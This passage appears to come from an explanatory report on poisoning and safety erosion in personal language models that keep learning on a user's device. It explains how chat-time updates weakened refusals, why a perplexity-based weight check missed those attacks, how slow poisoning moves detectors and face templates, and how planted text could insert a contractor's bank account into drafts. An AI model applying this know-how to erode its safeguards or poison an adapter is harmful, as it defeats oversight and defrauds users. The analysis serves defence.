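Replacing the text removed most of the rise. On average, the rate after harmless replacements was the same as without updates, while harmful messages on another topic raised it by about 4 points. Individual results varied more. Llama's rate rose by 10 points after harmless text on the same topic, but with only 100 behaviours, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

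The comparison shows that the content of the updates mattered, not just that the weights changed. It doesn't contradict the evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals. Feng and colleagues made at most eleven updates per chat, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on thousands of examples. Feng's adapters also learned only from users' messages, so their training data contained no examples of an assistant complying with a request.

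Message order affected the updates less than it affected the chat. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the first eleven messages, success rates fell both with and without updates, but the updates still added 16 to 26 percentage points to the ten-answer rate. An adapter that learns from scattered messages may therefore show much of the same effect.

Updates did not consistently help two other kinds of attack, which kept openly harmful text out of the earlier messages. The change in the ten-answer rate ranged from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise for one, and no result changed by more than 2.5 points for the other. This fits the replacement test, but these chats had only four updates each instead of eleven, so less training may also have contributed.

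### Screening messages and checking weights

Feng and colleagues tested two safeguards. One was a safety classifier that read each message before the adapter learned from it. It flagged all 100 attack chats before the final request, but on average it first flagged a message at about the seventh, when the adapter would already have trained on five or six earlier ones. A personal device should therefore reject the flagged message and restore the adapter to its state before the chat.

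The tests did not include an attacker who knows about the classifier and words his messages to avoid it. The attacks without openly harmful text suggest that this might weaken his attack, since the text that gets past a classifier most easily also taught the adapter little. But those attacks were not designed to avoid a classifier, and an attacker who tried might find text that gets past it and still weakens the safety training. The result also covers only attack chats, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would interrupt an honest user.

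The other safeguard checks the adapter instead of the text. Antonelli and colleagues designed it for companies that let customers train models. The company keeps a private list of 100 harmful requests, each with the opening of a compliant answer. After each round of training, it measures how far the perplexity of each answer has fallen and computes

score = average fall / standard deviation of the falls

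A high score means harmful answers in general have become more likely. In Antonelli and colleagues' own tests on four models, the check caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of harmless training requests. Those attacks trained the model on several harmful examples at once, which taught it to comply with all sorts of requests. Antonelli and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew or guessed the list could probably evade the check.

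With the published threshold of 0.77 for Qwen3 8B, the check flagged none of Feng and colleagues' 100 attack chats, 73 of which had succeeded with a single answer. With a new threshold chosen on half of the chats, it still flagged nothing in the other half. Scoring each update separately and taking the highest score flagged 80 per cent of attack chats at the published threshold, but also 81 per cent of ordinary ones.

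The formula explains the failure. Suppose training lowers the perplexity of just one of the 100 answers, by an amount *D*, and doesn't change the others. The average fall is D/100 and the standard deviation is D/10, so the score is 0.1. The score is the same however large *D* is, because the average and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to it. The score would pass a threshold of 0.77 only if the perplexity of at least 38 of the 100 answers fell by *D*.

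The adapters in these chats had changed in roughly this narrow way. Without the conversation, Qwen3 8B's adapter raised the one-answer success rate on its own chat's final request from 1 to 8 per cent. On the final requests of the other 99 chats, the rate was 2.1 per cent. Averaging over a broad list therefore hid the change. The largest fall on any single request might reveal it, but only if the list includes the right request, and ordinary training may sometimes cause large falls on single requests too.

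Testing the model's answers directly can also miss weakened safety training. Qi and colleagues trained a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests without the trigger, not far from the original model's 1.8 per cent, but to 63.3 per cent of those with it.

In Feng and colleagues' attack, the attacker is the person typing in the chat. On Ana's laptop, that could be someone who has borrowed it, or Ana herself if she wants the assistant to stop refusing. The contractor could attack this way only if the laptop also trained on messages it receives. Feng and colleagues discarded each adapter when its chat ended, so their results don't show whether the effect would fade after a month of training on Ana's letters, or whether more chats on the same subject would add to it.

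## Slow poisoning and what can be proved against it

If a device judges each new message against its current adapter, each message it accepts slightly changes what it will accept next. An attacker can therefore move the adapter far from where it started by sending a long series of messages that are each only slightly unusual.

Researchers studied slow poisoning long before personal language models existed, in systems that learn what normal web traffic looks like and in phones that keep updating their record of the owner's face. These systems are simple enough that researchers can work out how many samples an attacker needs.

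### Sixty samples or nineteen hundred

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that turns each sample into a point and keeps track of the centre of everything it considers normal. It accepts a new sample if the point lies within a fixed distance of the centre, here 1. An accepted sample then pulls the centre towards itself:

new centre = (1 − w) · old centre + w · sample

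The attacker does best by placing every sample at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction he wants the centre to go. Each sample moves the centre and the edge by *w*, so he can place the next one further out. If *w* is always 0.05, moving the centre by 3 takes 3/0.05 = 60 samples.

If the centre is the average of all samples so far, each new sample counts for less than the one before. Starting from *n* honest samples, *i* attack samples move the centre by about

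ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker needs *n* · (e³ − 1) samples to move the centre by 3, or about 1,900 if *n* is 100. If the contractor gets a text into Ana's training data every third day and nothing pulls the centre back, he needs six months to add 60 samples and almost 16 years to add 1,900.

Part of this difference comes from the starting weight, because one sample among 100 has a weight of only 0.01. With the weight fixed at 0.01, the attacker needs 300 samples. The rest of the difference arises because the weight keeps shrinking.

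Averaging everything also makes the system slow to follow a real change. The table shows how long the centre takes to follow Ana's letters if they all suddenly move to a new point.

| How the centre moves | Attack samples to move it by 3 | Honest samples to get halfway to the new point | Honest samples to get 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.05 | 60 | 14 | 45 |
| Fixed weight of 0.01 | 300 | 69 | 230 |
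| Average of everything, starting from 100 samples | 1,900 | 100 | 900 |
| Average of everything, starting from 1,000 samples | 19,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The last two columns assume that the device accepts all of Ana's letters. If her new style is at a distance of 3, this detector would reject them all, even though it accepts the contractor's gradual approach to the same point.

Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that stores a fixed number of samples and, when a new one arrives, discards the stored sample most similar to it. This keeps the stored samples varied, but the attack still advanced at a steady rate. On real web requests, attackers had to replace at most 35 per cent of the 250 stored samples before the detector accepted a harmful request.

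### Changing whose face a phone accepts

A phone that recognises faces stores measurements of its owner's face, called a template. A face's appearance changes with age, beards and lighting, so some phones add new samples to the template after a successful match. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) simulated an attacker who uses these updates to get his own face accepted.

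The attacker has one photograph of the owner and can stand in front of the camera. He wears glasses printed with a colour pattern that a program designs to make the phone's measurements of his face fall between those of his bare face and the owner's. Each time the phone accepts this face and adds it to the template, he prints new glasses that disguise him a little less, until the phone accepts him without glasses.

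Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims on three face-recognition networks, adding the glasses to photographs digitally. Each template began with ten samples. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The ranges are across the three networks.

| The system accepts a face if it is close to | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
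|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the template | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The average, with recent samples weighted more heavily | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Any single sample in the template | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

Giving recent samples more weight made the attack much faster, as the calculation for web traffic would suggest. The system still recognised the owner almost as well as before, so she had no reason to suspect an attack. The attack was much weaker, succeeding around 15 per cent of the time, when the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network from the one he was attacking.

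Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a detector for the attack. Malicious samples all lead towards the attacker's face, so the detector measures each new sample's direction from the owner's average and looks for consecutive samples that point the same way. It caught over 99 per cent of attacks by the second malicious sample. It missed 5 to 8 per cent of malicious samples and wrongly flagged the same share of honest ones when the threshold was set to make those two error rates equal. The error rates rose to between 11 and 15 per cent when the owner wore glasses or sunglasses, because glasses also shift every sample in the same direction.

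On Ana's laptop, her move to the law firm would resemble the sunglasses case, since every formal letter would shift the model in the same direction. The contractor would also be harder to catch than the face attacker, because his samples arrive among dozens of Ana's own and two of them are seldom consecutive.

### Honest samples that pull the centre back

So far, the attacker has supplied every sample that moves the centre. If he supplies only a share *v* of them, and the honest samples stay around the original centre, they pull it back harder the further it moves. The two forces balance at

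greatest average displacement = v / (1 − v)

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the samples can move the centre by only 0.05, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3 requires 75 per cent of the samples. This limit applies when each sample has a fixed weight, so a device can have the limit without adapting more slowly over the years.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on web traffic with 20 kinds of attack. The harmful requests lay just outside the accepted region, at distances of 0.06 to 0.18, so the attacker needed to control between 5.5 and 15 per cent of the traffic. For one of these attacks, the formula gave a minimum share of 15.2 per cent, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16 per cent.

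The formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest samples, but a centre that has moved far enough starts to exclude them, which increases the attacker's share of the accepted samples. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend collecting new data for a period, such as a day, and checking how many known good samples the updated detector would reject. If the number is too high, the system restores a safe earlier state and stops learning. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a phone has no such set of samples, and that their attack hardly increased rejections of the owner. The check can also miss a poisoned adapter, because the adapter can learn the contractor's account number and still predict Ana's ordinary letters as well as before.

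### From templates to adapters

Gradient descent also follows the template formula when a model learns a single number by minimising squared error, with *w* as the learning rate. An adapter that starts each night from the previous night's version therefore resembles a template with a fixed weight. An adapter that the device retrains on Ana's whole history is closer to an average of everything, and it has the same weakness. In the film-genre test by Xie and colleagues, such an adapter did no better than chance on preferences that users had reversed.

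The numbers for face templates don't carry over to adapters. A face sample at the edge of the accepted region always moves the template by the same amount, whereas a message changes an adapter less once the adapter predicts it well, so nobody can say how many messages correspond to a distance of 3. A phone can repair a face template by deleting the bad samples and recomputing the average, but it can't repair an adapter this way because the adapter keeps no separate record of what each message contributed.

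The contractor's task is easier than the face attacker's in two ways. He needs no special glasses, because ordinary fluent English can pass a gate that scores text by its likelihood. He also needs to change only how the adapter handles payment instructions, and most of Ana's letters don't counteract his text there because they contain no account numbers. If his text makes up 2 per cent of her training data but 60 per cent of the examples with bank details, the formula gives a limit of 0.02 for the first share and 1.5 for the second. The second limit is probably the better guide, but none of these experiments tested that inference.

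### Text planted by outsiders

The contractor can influence only the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from attacks in which someone also controls the training procedure. Two of the properties it uses to compare attacks matter especially for planted text. The first is whether a person checking the poisoned examples would find anything wrong with them. Ana's reply to a genuine invoice, with the invoice quoted below it, would pass that check. The second is persistence, which includes whether the effect survives further training on clean data, such as the nightly training on Ana's laptop.

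Most of the evidence about changes to weights comes from attacks in which the attacker writes complete training examples or rates a model's answers. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that produced lasting, targeted behaviour by corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such data. Hillel and colleagues' malicious ratings worked at about 1 per cent. An e-mail sender controls less than these attackers did, because he supplies only fragments of what Ana sends.

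A web page's author has even less control. His text matters only if Ana copies it or the device trains on what she reads, and he can't see how her adapter is changing. The contractor at least gets her replies, which may show him whether the assistant has begun to fill in his details. Such knowledge seems to help, since the face attack worked far less often on an unfamiliar network.

Stored memories need a separate analysis because results about weights don't show how easily someone can plant a false note. If the assistant saves a false statement about where rent should go just once, without 60 repetitions, that statement can affect the next draft and any later one until Ana deletes it.

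A device that uses both notes and an adapter could turn a false note into a lasting change. The note puts the wrong account number into several drafts, Ana sends them without looking closely, and the adapter trains on them. Deleting the note would then leave the number in the weights.

### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

Testing a system against known attacks doesn't show what a cleverer attacker could do. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits, known as certificates, that hold whatever strategy the attacker uses, even if he sees the model after every update before choosing the next sample.

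They assume that each sample is malicious with a fixed probability *p*, and that malicious samples come from a fixed, limited set. To find a limit on the average damage, they give every possible state of the model a score and calculate

limit = largest value of (damage now + expected change in the score at the next update)

"Largest" here means the largest over every state of the model and every sample the attacker could send. Over a long run, the rises and falls in the score cancel out, so the average damage can't exceed the limit. Any score gives a valid limit, but finding one that gives a useful limit is hard.

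The template is a simple example. Let *x* be its position, and let each update give the new sample a weight of 0.05. Honest samples average 0, and a fraction *p* of samples are malicious, with values *z* between −1 and 1. If the damage is *x* and the score is 20*x*, one update changes the score by −*x* + *pz* on average. Adding the damage leaves *pz*, which is at most *p*. So if 5 per cent of samples are malicious, the average long-run position is at most 0.05, however the attacker chooses *z*.

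When the set of malicious samples is fixed, an attacker who supplies 75 per cent of the samples can move this template by at most 0.75 on average, compared with 3 when the accepted region moves with the centre. Even if he supplies every sample, he can't move it by more than 1. A device could get the same protection by always judging new text against the base model instead of the current adapter, but it would then never accept a new habit of Ana's that lay outside the original region.

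Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which separate categories with a weighted sum. On image tasks with 1 to 5 per cent malicious data, no attack they tried exceeded the certified limit. They also used the certificates to choose learning rates and penalties that made a model harder to poison. They left deep networks to future work. For an adapter, the calculation would have to cover every possible combination of values for hundreds of thousands of weights in a model that is far from linear.

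### Learning from votes

Labiad and colleagues prove a limit that does apply to large language models, but only when they are trained with BBoxER, an unusual method that uses no gradients. BBoxER tries a change to some of the weights, compares the new version with earlier ones on the whole dataset, and records only which did better. In one experiment, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 54.4 to 60.0 per cent.

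In the simplest case, each comparison is a majority vote in which every example counts once. An attacker who changes a few votes can alter the result only if it is close. For *b* comparisons with *s* independent votes each, Labiad and colleagues give this limit on the probability that changing *m* votes per comparison alters the final model:

probability ≤ b · (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

The limit is useful only with a very large number of votes. One of their standard settings used 150 comparisons on 7,473 mathematics problems. With one changed vote per comparison, the limit is 2.08, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5 per cent would take about 13 million votes. A company with many users might collect that many, but if Ana had 1,000 rated drafts, the limit would guarantee nothing after 26 comparisons.

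The formula may also underestimate an attacker's chances when votes are close. If 100 people vote at random and an attacker can then change ten votes, he can reverse the result about 95 per cent of the time, but the formula gives 84 per cent.

BBoxER only runs the model, so it needs little memory and would suit a phone in that respect. However, 150 comparisons on 100 messages would need 15,000 runs. Based on Song and Tang's timings, each run would take about three seconds for a 256-token message, so the total would be roughly 13 hours.

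### What differential privacy can guarantee

Differentially private training, with its clipped gradients and added noise, also gives a limit on poisoning. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) treats an attack with *k* poisoned records as *k* single changes made one after another. Each change can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so together they give

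probability with poisoning ≤ e^(kε) × probability without poisoning

This leaves out the small allowance δ in the usual definition. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) calls the extension to several records "group privacy".

At ε = 1, one poisoned record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7, and ten can multiply it by at most about 22,000. If a clean adapter would put the contractor's account number into somebody else's payment once in 100,000 drafts, one poisoned record could raise this to at most 2.7 in 100,000. Ten could raise it to at most 22 per cent. With twelve, the calculated bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it sets no limit.

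A smaller ε helps, but the protection weakens as records accumulate. At ε = 0.1, the factor is only 2.7 for ten records but about 160,000 for the contractor's 120 messages in a year. At ε = 0.01, the factor for all 120 is 3.3. The same limit then applies to 120 letters from Ana to her brother, because the guarantee limits the learning of nicknames and account numbers alike. If the base model would use his nickname once in 10,000 drafts, her adapter could use it at most 3.3 times in 10,000.

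These figures are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes successful tests of private training as a defence. Poisoned examples often produced gradients that were unusually long and unusual in direction, so clipping and noise weakened them. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) calls the theoretical limit loose and describes early results that showed some protection against particular poisoning attacks but little promise against backdoors. The contractor's messages look like ordinary business mail, so their gradients may not be unusual enough for clipping to reduce them more than others.

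### When one person supplies all the data

All these guarantees weaken as the attacker supplies more of the data. The table applies Kloft and Laskov's formula to a shared model trained on a million examples and to a personal adapter trained on eight.

| Malicious examples | Share | Greatest average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 1 |
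| 6 of 8 | 75% | 3 |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | No limit |

The laptop can't compare Ana with other users, so whoever types most on it looks like the normal user. If six of eight examples are in a new style, Ana may have changed jobs or her colleague may have borrowed the laptop, and counting examples can't show which. Labiad and colleagues' assumption that votes are independent fails here too, because someone who borrows the laptop for an evening casts many votes with the same aim.

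The device therefore needs evidence from outside the training data. Lovisotto and colleagues describe two examples from face recognition. Windows Hello asked users for their PIN or password before it updated a template, and Face ID could learn from a face it had rejected if the correct passcode followed promptly. A similar check before an adapter learns a large change would stop a borrower who doesn't know Ana's PIN, but not the contractor, because Ana would enter the PIN herself.

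The maker could also supply the honest majority. If half of every training batch is the maker's own prompts with the base model's answers, an attacker who writes everything else still controls only half of the data. In the template model, this limits the displacement to 1. If the maker supplies 90 per cent, the limit is 0.11. These examples work much like a penalty with its anchor fixed at the base model, and they have the same drawback, because when half of the samples come from the maker, the centre moves only halfway to Ana's own habits. The examples also protect only the subjects they cover, so the maker would have to include payment instructions.

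An owner who wants to remove the safeguards can delete the maker's examples and supply all the data, so no limit that depends on the attacker's share of the data applies to him.
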